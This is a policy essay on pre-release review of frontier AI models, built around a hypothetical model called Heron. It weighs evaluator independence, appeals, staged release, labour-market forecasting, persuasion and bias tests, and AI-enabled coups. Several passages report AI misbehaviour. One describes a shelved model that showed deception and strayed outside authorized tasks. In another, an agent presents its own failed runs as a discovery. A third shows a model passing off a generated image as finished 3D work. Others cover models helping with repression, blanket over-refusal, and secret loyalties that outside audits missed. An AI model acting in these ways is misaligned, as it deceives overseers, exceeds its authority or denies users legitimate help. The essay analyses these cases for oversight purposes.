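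OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use as soon as they read about it. Under a pass gate, though, the developer shouldn't be able to launch during the delay, or customers would get the model before they could learn what was wrong with it.

Embedded evaluators can also become too close to the people they check. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) notes that METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

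A law could fix the last problem by giving evaluators a right of access that the company couldn't revoke. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 suggests that access alone would not be enough. When the bank failed, its supervisors at the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of its weaknesses but had not made it fix them in time. If Heron's evaluators report a danger, the law should give the developer a deadline to fix it and set a consequence for missing the deadline, such as an automatic halt to staff use.

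### The finding, the decision and the appeal

In early May, the evaluators deliver a written finding. Suppose Heron broke into 14 of 20 practice networks with its safeguards off. With the safeguards on, testers posing as customers got into two, and the developer's monitoring caught one of those intrusions. In it, the evaluators would also describe what they could not test.

It would not settle whether Heron was safe enough. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from a set of models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic believed they had not, and was free to act on that view. Under a pass gate, someone outside the company would have to choose between the two views.

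A reviewer could approve or refuse Heron outright, but two intrusions out of 20 might be acceptable if the users are a bank's security team and unacceptable if they are anonymous. A reviewer who could attach conditions might approve Heron only for customers who had proved their identity. Conditions make refusals rarer, but someone has to check that the developer meets them.

If the reviewer misses the deadline, a single extension would be better than automatic approval, which would reward a developer for sending in thousands of pages at the last minute. The reviewer should have to give a decision and explain it in writing by the end of that extension, so that officials can't block Heron by doing nothing.

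Companies sometimes decide not to release models they have developed. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters story, "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports." Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The problems reportedly included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

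The case shows that a reviewer could refuse a model for how it behaves as well as for what it can do, and that a refusal need not delay a company for long. It is weaker evidence that companies can be trusted to review their own models, because OpenAI both wrote the standard and applied it. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, and a board committee oversees the decision. A company whose rival was launching the same week might decide differently.

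If the reviewer refuses to approve Heron, the developer should be able to appeal. Judges could rehear all the evidence or check only that the reviewer followed the law and had good reasons. A full rehearing would leave technical questions to people with little technical training. The narrower check is faster and closer to how American courts usually treat agencies' factual decisions, but judges might then uphold a refusal based on poor science. Anthropic's framework would add a fast hearing to limit the cost to the developer.

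Appeals could also bias the reviewer toward approval. If only developers can appeal, the reviewer could be taken to court for wrongly refusing a model but not for wrongly approving one. A law could let state attorneys general challenge approvals too, or require any evaluator who disagreed with the decision to publish a dissent.

### Release in stages, and taking a model back

On June 1, the developer releases Heron to 2,000 verified business customers for 90 days. Real customers will try things that evaluators didn't. But as with Ball's case for learning from wide use, this is safer for discovering moderate harms than catastrophic ones, because even one customer among the 2,000 could use Heron to attack a hospital.

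During those 90 days, the developer will keep adjusting Heron's filters, instructions and tools. Brundage and colleagues would treat an audit's conclusions as valid only while its assumptions hold. Automated monitoring would track the parts that change daily, a new release or serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would examine things that change more slowly, like management, once or twice a year. They concede that there is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new certificate, so the earlier problem of small updates adding up to a large change remains unresolved.

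The approval also needs an end date. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, on limited evidence and on condition that the manufacturer run another trial. The results, published in 2019, showed no benefit. The FDA did not withdraw its approval until 2023, after a long dispute with the manufacturer. If the approval had expired automatically, the manufacturer would have had to persuade the FDA to renew it. Heron's 90-day approval should therefore expire automatically unless the developer shows that the first stage went well.

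Once customers depend on Heron, switching it off will itself cause harm. A hospital that uses it to patch software can't replace it immediately. The reviewer could begin with smaller steps, such as disabling one dangerous tool or stopping new sales, and keep full withdrawal for emergencies. None of these steps work for published weights, because nobody can recall them. A model released that way would have to pass the whole review, including tests with its safeguards removed, before release.

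### What a broad test would change

So far, reviewers have had to answer only whether Heron could help cause a catastrophe. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors also examine some wider harms, including emotional dependence on AI and encouragement of self-harm. But they leave out "economic transformation generally" and other effects of society's gradual adaptation to AI, because an auditor can't easily link these to one company's actions. They don't object to others auditing them.

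A legislature that wanted the panel to judge economic and political effects would need to add other experts, such as labor economists and election specialists. It could require separate written findings from each group so that a security expert doesn't vote on wage forecasts. The economists would need evidence that the developer may not have, such as which employers plan to buy Heron and what work they expect it to do, so the panel would need the power to question those employers too.

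The panel could also hold public hearings, where it would hear from programmers who expected to lose work and small firms that couldn't afford to secure their networks without Heron. The panel would learn about effects that no test of Heron could reveal, but the best-organized groups would probably dominate the hearings. Part of each hearing would also have to be private, because publicly discussing how Heron breaks into networks would help attackers.

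The reviewer would rely more on conditions of approval than it would under a narrow test. Besides notice periods and retraining money, it might require the developer to share data on which jobs customers were automating, or to refuse to sell Heron to political campaigns before an election. The reviewer could check fairly easily whether the developer had met these conditions, but it would find it much harder to tell whether the conditions had protected anyone.

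Someone must still decide how many lost jobs are too many. Experts have no special authority on that question, so a legislature could have the panel publish an estimate of the losses and an elected body decide whether to accept them. The panel might estimate, for example, that Heron would displace between 20,000 and 150,000 programmers within two years. Voters would then know which politicians were responsible for the decision. But politicians could reject a model that had passed every technical test, and they might be tempted to pressure the panel for an estimate that suited them.

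This split would be awkward in the United States. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, neither house of Congress can overturn an agency's decision by its own vote. Both houses would have to pass a measure and send it to the president. If every release needed such a measure, few models would come out. If a measure were needed only to stop a release, Congress would rarely pass one, and in practice an official appointed by the president would make the decision.

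The reviewers would also struggle to finish the broad review by June 1. An economic forecast, a round of hearings and a political decision could easily take longer than the three months between the developer's notice and that date. Since employers who can't buy Heron will often buy something similar, it might make more sense to hold one economic hearing a year for all frontier models and set conditions that apply to every developer. The reviewers could then check Heron against those conditions without forecasting its effects separately. If Heron turned out to be much better at replacing programmers than any model considered at the last hearing, the reviewers would need the power to call another one.

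## Whether evaluators could judge economic safety

Labor economists reviewing Heron would need to know what work it can do, what employers will do with it, and what will then happen to jobs, wages and market power. They could test only the model's abilities before release. They would have to predict how thousands of separate businesses would use it, and any forecast of job losses would depend on that prediction.

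### Testing what work a model can do

OpenAI built *GDPval*, one of the best-known tests of how well models do office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 US occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each. In one, an account manager prepares a price quote for a customer who wants medical equipment. Other experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human's, ideally without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call a tie.

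In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

A second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), produced very different results. It uses 240 projects, most of them from freelancers who had already done the work for clients. The projects include animations, product designs and floor plans, and their median price was $200. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The best AI agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

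GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of the time on GDPval but passed only 6.3% of the freelance projects. If a law barred any model that could do more than half of the work in a test, whether GPT-5.5 could be sold would depend on which test the law used.

The freelance projects take people longer on average than GDPval's tasks, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer projects. The kind of work seems to matter more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, while the freelance projects involve more video, design and 3D modeling. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the gap to the content and context of the tasks.

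Both tests leave out physical work and most of the conversation that goes into a job. A model gets complete instructions and one attempt, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even very high scores would not show that AI could do whole jobs. They expect people in these occupations to spend less time producing work and more time planning it, delegating it to AI and checking the results.

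Epoch AI, which published Brand and Burnham's analysis, has since tested models on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that six models all still fell short of the employee standard.

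However, Epoch had dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. An employer may change very little while a model's score climbs from 65% to 95%, because someone still has to check all its output. Once checking is no longer worthwhile, the employer can hand the whole task to the model. A steady rise in scores could therefore lead to a sudden change in how an office works.

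Evaluators could run tests like these during a review. GDPval used nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each took more than an hour, so testing one model takes at least 2,000 hours of expert time. Fifty experts could do that in a little over a week.

AI judges would be cheaper than human ones, but they aren't good enough yet. The Center for AI Safety adjusted an AI judge until it matched human verdicts on older models. That judge then gave GPT-5.5 a pass rate of 17.9% on the freelance projects, nearly three times the rate from human judges. For one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture of a bathroom. The picture came from an image generator rather than the model, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

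A law would also have to name the tests in advance. An October 2026 EconoTimes article noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included no GDPval score. A developer that can choose which results to publish can make a model look harmless to a labor regulator while still advertising it to customers as powerful.

Test designers may also care about something other than workers. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, picked 11 fields where they expect the most capable AI to be most valuable, such as chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12%. They consider it a mistake to choose fields by their share of the economy. Their approach makes sense for tracking the most advanced models, but a reviewer worried about layoffs would want to test the work that employs the most people, including low-paid work.

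### From tasks to jobs

Suppose reviewers find that a model could do 40% of the work of an industry's 1,000,000 office workers, and they expect employers to use it for a quarter of that. The model would then do 10% of the office work, which is equivalent to the work of 100,000 full-time employees.

The number of people who would lose their jobs depends on what employers do with the work the model saves. An insurance company that processes claims faster could dismiss some of its clerks, but it could also clear its backlog, cut overtime or take on more customers. For a model that saves the work of 100,000 people, 10,000 would lose their jobs if employers turned 10% of the saved work into job cuts, and 60,000 would if they turned 60% of it into job cuts.

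Better testing would hardly narrow this range. If the true share of work the model could do were anywhere from 36% to 44%, the saved work would equal 90,000 to 110,000 jobs. Uncertainty about adoption widens the forecast much more. If employers might use the model for 10% to 50% of the work it could do, the forecast would run from 4,000 to 120,000 job cuts.

Adoption depends partly on price. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks. The freelance test shows how this can happen. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each project. If it spent the full budget every time and produced acceptable work on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged an average of $633. A client could do much better by using AI only for the kinds of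 work it handles well, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists sound effects, logos and report writing among these. A price cut could also change the calculation overnight, even if the model stayed the same.

Developers can see some of what customers do after release. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with its Claude models by the occupational tasks they resemble, and by whether people hand over a whole task (automation) or work on it with the model. Its September 2025 report found that 77% of business use through Anthropic's programming interface was automation, a much higher share than in its chat service.

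The Anthropic Economic Index helps reviewers see which occupations employers are trying to automate. But it covers only one company's customers, and reviewers can't tell from a conversation in which Claude writes an invoice whether a bookkeeper lost a job, worked fewer hours or took on another client. Reviewers would also have no such data for a new model until after its release, so they would have to rely on data from earlier models. That data will mislead them if the new model can do work that the earlier ones couldn't.

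### What has happened to workers so far

In August 2025, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of US payroll records. They found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to employment among people of the same age in less exposed work. Older workers in those occupations did not suffer the same decline. The losses were concentrated where people used AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them.

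Other economists doubted that AI was the cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors had tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same company and by repeating the analysis without technology firms. These checks account for a slump that affects all of a company's staff equally, but they work less well if a company stops hiring juniors whenever money is tight, even without AI.

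Two other studies from 2025 found little effect. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution saw no clear disruption across the US labor market since the launch of ChatGPT. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined records for 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and ruled out average effects larger than about 1% on earnings or hours. These findings don't contradict the Stanford result, because young people in a few occupations are a small part of any workforce. All three studies predate the models now on sale, so they are weak evidence about Heron's effects.

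More recent data from the freelance platform Upwork point to harm that counting jobs would not reveal. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang's study of 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT arrived, demand for the most exposed kinds of work fell by about 7%. A freelancer's profile, including education, work history and ratings, also became roughly 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while the hourly rate became more useful. An experienced translator might still have work, but would find it harder to charge more than a beginner.

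OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, reports on a more hopeful part of the same market, where AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. OpenAI and Upwork both have a commercial interest in that result, but it doesn't contradict the earlier study. Clients may be paying less for routine writing and more for people who can build something with AI, and these may be different freelancers.

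Challenger, Gray and Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the US job cuts that companies attribute to AI. The count depends on what companies choose to say. One chief executive may prefer to credit AI for cuts caused by a bad year, while another may keep quiet about AI to avoid a fight with employees. The count also leaves out junior jobs that companies never advertised, which may explain the decline the Stanford economists found.

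### Why one release is hard to blame

Even with perfect labor statistics, a reviewer could not tell which model had caused a layoff, because the leading models perform about equally well on tests of professional work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, an outside version of GDPval, ranks models by Elo score. Its top three models, from Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot, are within ten points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of the time. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which tests longer professional tasks, the best models from Google, Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI passed between 42.6% and 45.9% of 122 tasks, a difference of four tasks.

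Suppose reviewers expect employers to use a new model to cut 30,000 jobs, but nine out of ten of those cuts would happen anyway with a rival's model. Refusing the new model would save 3,000 jobs. The reviewers could try to refuse all such models, but they would also have to withdraw similarly capable models already on sale from customers who rely on them.

Progress may also be too gradual for any one release to stand out. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They found that AI has mostly improved steadily across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in just a few kinds. If so, reviewers could approve a dozen releases that each bring a small change but together transform an occupation. This strengthens the case for one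 yearly hearing on all frontier models.

If a model were far ahead of its rivals, reviewers could attribute more of the economic effects to its release, and refusing approval would protect more jobs, at least until a competitor caught up. The developer would also have more power to raise prices, since customers would have no comparable model to switch to. The case for reviewing a single model's economic effects is therefore strongest when one company has a large lead.

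### A gain for the country and a loss for a few

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026, US consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. This consumer surplus comes to roughly $500 per US resident.

Suppose the 60,000 people who lose their jobs in the worse version of the earlier example each lose $50,000 a year. Their losses total $3 billion a year, less than 2% of the consumers' gain, so a reviewer who added up gains and losses would approve the model. But each of those workers would be about $49,500 a year worse off, even after counting an average share of the benefits.

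New jobs may not go to the people who lost their old ones. Building data centers creates work for electricians, but a graphic designer in Chicago who loses her job can't easily become an electrician in rural Texas. A test of economic safety that measured only total employment would miss losses like hers.

### What a review could require instead of a forecast

A reviewer could leave the number of lost jobs unpredicted and attach conditions that help people prepare for the losses or respond to them.

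Developers could run a fixed set of task tests and publish estimates of each occupation's exposure to AI. The closest proposal is S. 2938, the U.S. Senate testing bill, which would have the Energy Department update its findings on labor-market competition every year. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that tests of ability can give earlier warning than data on adoption, which may take years to show an effect. Colleges and unions could use the results to plan. But an official report that a model does 85% of a bookkeeper's tasks as well as a bookkeeper would also help advertise the model, and might persuade some employers to cut staff too soon.

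**Notice to employers and workers.** US law already requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. A notice period before a model's release would let workers learn about the model before their employers can use it. None of the bills described earlier would require one. In November 2025, Senators Hawley and Warner proposed a related bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department every quarter. The reports would include cuts that companies never announce publicly, although companies would still decide which layoffs to attribute to AI.

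Developers already limit some early releases for security reasons, but those bills don't use staged release to protect jobs. A labor economist would probably learn very little from one. A 90-day trial with 2,000 customers could expose a faulty safeguard, but few businesses reorganize a department in 90 days, and the customers who volunteer may not be typical employers.

Ball's plan includes sharing usage data with economists, and Anthropic already publishes some voluntarily. A law could require every large developer to report the same categories of use on the same schedule, so that economists could combine the data and compare occupations. This seems like one of the most useful conditions because it is cheap and requires no predictions. Developers would have to group the data so that nobody could identify a customer.

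**Triggers tied to labor statistics.** The automatic wage insurance suggested earlier has a precedent in economist Claudia Sahm's 2019 proposal that the government send people money once unemployment rises half a percentage point above its recent low. A similar rule for AI could depend on employment among young people in exposed occupations. According to Windfall Trust, Anthropic has presented policies for different economic scenarios, including adjustment assistance for displaced workers. These are proposals for economic policy and not conditions for releasing a model.

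Besides releasing money, a trigger could require the reviewer to hold a new hearing. It should not automatically stop sales, because an ordinary recession could set it off. The trigger could also go off too late. Windfall Trust describes a new theory that automation will arrive later than people expect but then spread faster. If that is right, the statistics could look normal until shortly before many people lost their jobs, so a legislature would need to set up the payments before the statistics changed.

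Competition authorities already measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the results. Under the US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800. Four AI companies with equal shares would score 2,500. If one of them released a much better model and took half the market, and the other three split the rest equally, the score would rise to about 3,330.

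A reviewer could forbid exclusive contracts or require the developer to sell the model to competing businesses on equal terms. An accounting firm that owned a stake in the developer couldn't then keep the best model from other accountants. S. 2938 would have the government study competition, but none of the bills described earlier makes a limit on market share a condition of release. Such a limit would be hard to defend because a developer could fail it by making the product most customers wanted.

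### Protecting jobs by refusing products

Refusing to approve a model in order to protect jobs could preserve an old way of working long after most people had stopped wanting it. New Jersey banned drivers from pumping their own gas in 1949, officially because of the fire risk. Drivers in nearly every other state learned to do it safely, but New Jersey kept its ban, partly because by then customers liked the service and attendants needed the work. Oregon had a similar ban from 1951 until 2023.

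Refusing a model on economic grounds would create a group of people with an interest in keeping it blocked. If a reviewer blocked a bookkeeping model, people would go on training as bookkeepers, and every year there would be more of them to oppose its approval. Small businesses would keep paying for work that a machine could do more cheaply. The refusal would also do nothing for people losing their jobs for reasons unrelated to AI.

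Supporters of an economic test can reply that a delay has value even if the change is inevitable. A bookkeeper aged 62 may need only three more years of work before retiring, and a student who learns about the model in time can choose another career. This is a good argument for a delay with a fixed end date, after which the developer could sell the model whatever the reviewer thought about jobs. The argument is weak for an open-ended refusal, because new students would keep entering the occupation. The objection also barely applies to collecting usage data or tying payments to labor statistics, since neither would stop a business from buying the model.

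## Whether evaluators could judge social and political safety

Evaluators can learn more before release about a model's social effects than about its economic ones. They can read a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager, but to predict its economic effects they would have to guess what employers will do. They can also measure how much a conversation with the model changes people's political opinions, at least in a study. They can test much less of the model's effect on the distribution of political power, which depends mostly on who controls the model and who could stop them.

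### Harm to users

OpenAI tests its models on difficult conversations based on real ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers six areas for users under 18: self-harm, eating disorders, sexual content, gore, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and dangerous challenges or age-restricted goods. Astra did better than the company's previous model in all six. Other tests spread the signs of distress over a long conversation, so the user's intent isn't clear from any single message.

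Developers can improve these scores quickly. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the version of GPT-5 that ChatGPT used in August 2025 gave acceptable answers in 27.3% of test conversations with users who showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. The version launched seven weeks later, on October 3, gave acceptable answers in 92.6%. The score for avoiding unhealthy emotional dependence rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. A reviewer could therefore refuse a model on these grounds without keeping it off the market for long.

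But OpenAI created both tests for the October update, so a reviewer who had relied on the company's existing tests in August would have missed the problem while millions of people were using the model. OpenAI has since added both tests to its safety review before release. Reviewers would also need to repeat some tests themselves, because OpenAI set up a test of health questions wrongly and had to correct Astra's scores 19 days after publishing the system card.

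A good score doesn't measure how often a model will harm people. OpenAI explains that its test conversations are close to a worst case, and are typically very long and contain bad answers from earlier models. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reported the company's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people. The October version failed 2.4% of test conversations, but that rate can't be used to estimate how many bad conversations these users had each week, because they were mostly not having the conversations in the test.

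Counting a model's bad answers still wouldn't measure how many people it harms. Tegmark proposes that a product must not greatly increase the risk of suicide in children, a standard that is almost impossible to test directly. Suppose 10 in 100,000 teenagers die by suicide in a normal year, and a model would double that rate. In a year-long trial with 10,000 teenagers, researchers would expect two deaths instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. No ethics board would allow the trial anyway, so reviewers have to judge the model's answers and infer the danger from them.

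Researchers can run trials for milder harms. In 2025, a team from MIT and OpenAI had nearly 1,000 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day also reported more loneliness and dependence on it, but they chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. *Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, concludes that technical tests can't show whether a system has made people worse off than before. Researchers would need to measure people's condition before and after release. During a staged release, a developer could offer the model to a random half of its adult volunteers and compare the two groups after 90 days.

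Test results apply only to the product that evaluators tested. A company could build a companion app on an approved model and instruct it to act as a jealous girlfriend. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), which drew on interviews with 16 experts, warned that even small changes to an application can override a model's safety features. The institute wants regulators to be able to block models that appear unsafe, but it judged that, of three uses for evaluations, mandatory testing or licensing before release was then the least workable. A reviewer could require the companion app's maker to run the same tests on the finished product.

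### Influence on political opinion

The largest experiments on AI persuasion appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025. In the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) paid 76,977 British adults to talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

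In the average setup, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than people who hadn't had the conversation. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted participants from the first experiment a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

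In the *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of the effect remained after a month. The effect was much smaller than in the British study, probably because most Americans had already made up their minds about Trump. In a similar experiment on a less familiar question, a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effects exceeded 10 points.

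Both studies found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, some of it false. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a newer version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive setups, nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. If so, a developer could make a model more truthful without making it less persuasive, and a reviewer who tested only for accuracy would miss much of its influence.

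A reviewer could repeat this kind of experiment cheaply, since nine-minute conversations with 2,000 participants would take 300 hours in total. But refusing to approve a frontier model because it is persuasive might achieve little, because a campaign could do nearly as well with an older one. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model that can run on a laptop and added a system that picked the most persuasive of several possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Making a model ten times larger would add only about 1.6 points.

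### Why a study is not an election

The participants in these studies were paid to take part. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary of the *Nature* study, notes that they also knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. During a campaign, voters can close the chat window, and they also hear from the other side.

Suppose a million people vote in an election, and 50,000 of them are willing to discuss it with a campaign's chatbot. The conversation raises their support for its candidate by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and 1 point remains a month later. Most of them will vote as they would have anyway, since a person whose support rises from 20 to 21 still prefers the opponent. Even if one in a hundred switched sides, those 500 people would change the margin between the candidates by 1,000 votes, or a tenth of a percentage point. The opposing campaign's chatbot might win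 back just as many people.

A shift of a tenth of a percentage point can occasionally decide an election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. But the average effect of campaign advertising is also small. Vargiu and Nai give a realistic estimate of less than one percentage point for its effect on votes, and no regulator has to check whether a campaign advertisement is too persuasive before it runs.

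A political slant would be more dangerous in an assistant that people already use for homework and recipes. They would encounter it without agreeing to a political conversation, with no rival chatbot to offer opposing arguments, and they would be less on guard. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less effective at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Requiring campaigns to label their chatbots would therefore give voters some protection, but labels can't warn them about an undetected slant.

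### Tests of even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests for political slant in late 2025. OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to angrily partisan. It marked the model down for five faults, including stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's anger. It estimated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed signs of political bias.

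Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and another for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

The two companies measured different things. A chatbot that wrote an equally furious essay for each party would treat them alike, as Anthropic's main score requires, but OpenAI would mark it down for amplifying anger. Equal help can also conflict with accuracy. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims in the United States, Canada and Poland, although the researchers had told them to stick to facts. A developer could fix this by having the model make fewer claims for right-wing candidates, but its essays for them might then be shorter, which a test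 of equal treatment would count as bias.

The choice of questions can reverse the direction of the bias a test finds. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests for help in gaining power, such as a promotion or a competitor's license. When the request was to take power from someone else, the odds of a refusal were 16% lower if a foreigner was taking it from an American than if an American was taking it from a foreigner. When the request was to gain power at nobody's expense, the models favored Americans. A tester who used only one kind of request could therefore have real data showing that the models were biased against the United States or in its favor, depending on which kind they chose.

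These biases were also small. Refusal rates differed by at most 1.7 percentage points between users on the American side and users on the Chinese side. A reviewer could reasonably publish such a result, but would have trouble using it to justify withholding approval. Whoever writes the questions also has to decide where the political center is. A health policy that is moderate in Denmark may be on the far left in Texas, and testing can't settle which center is right. A government that approves models could therefore choose questions that suit it.

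### Coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined a more extreme political danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the past, coup leaders needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, who could stop a coup if enough of them refused. If AI systems did that work, a coup leader would need far fewer people.

They describe three ways this could happen, each of which gives evaluators something to check. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him. Someone could secretly train widely used systems to serve his interests. Or a few people, perhaps executives of an AI company, could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

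**Unlawful orders.** Evaluators can ask a model to help with repression and see whether it refuses. In March 2026 the political scientist Andrew Hall, in *The Dictatorship Eval*, tested five models on 138 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, such as one to identify protest organizers with facial recognition, while Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. When Hall presented requests as routine programming work on software plainly meant for repression, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning its purpose.

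Developers have since replaced most of these models, but a reviewer could run the same kind of test on new ones. The test would have to cover every major language in which the developer sells the model, because Martorell and colleagues found that most models refuse much more often in some languages than in others. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) adapted 96 of Hall's requests, on subjects from election manipulation to ethnic persecution, and repeated them in Chinese for models developed in China.

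A high refusal rate alone doesn't make a model politically safe. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison and Manuali (2026) asked models to help people get around rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of the time, often after acknowledging what was wrong with the rule. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on Hall's test, but it would also refuse to help a journalist get past a dictator's censors. Reviewers would need to test whether a model refuses legitimate requests as well as whether it complies with harmful ones.

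Evaluators would also have to decide which orders are illegitimate. Hall points out that a request to "optimize citizen engagement scoring" could come from an ordinary city government or a police state, and the model often can't distinguish the two. He also presents the view that a private company should not decide which instructions an elected government may give. The easiest orders to judge are those that a court has already forbidden or that are plainly criminal, such as an order to falsify a vote count.

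*A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has deliberately made it serve a particular person, company or country without telling its users or auditors. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. Musk's company xAI, which developed Grok, said it had not intended this. The case therefore may not fit the definition, but it shows how a product with a secret loyalty could behave.

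Evaluators could look for a hidden loyalty by comparing how the model treats similar parties. They might ask it to investigate accounting problems at its developer and at a rival, using identical evidence, and see whether it is more lenient toward one. Auditors who could only question models from outside have failed to detect secret loyalties in proof-of-concept models, according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*. A clean result from such an audit is therefore weak evidence that a model is loyal only to its users, though it would be more convincing if the auditors also had access to training records. A clear positive result would be a strong reason to refuse to approve the model.

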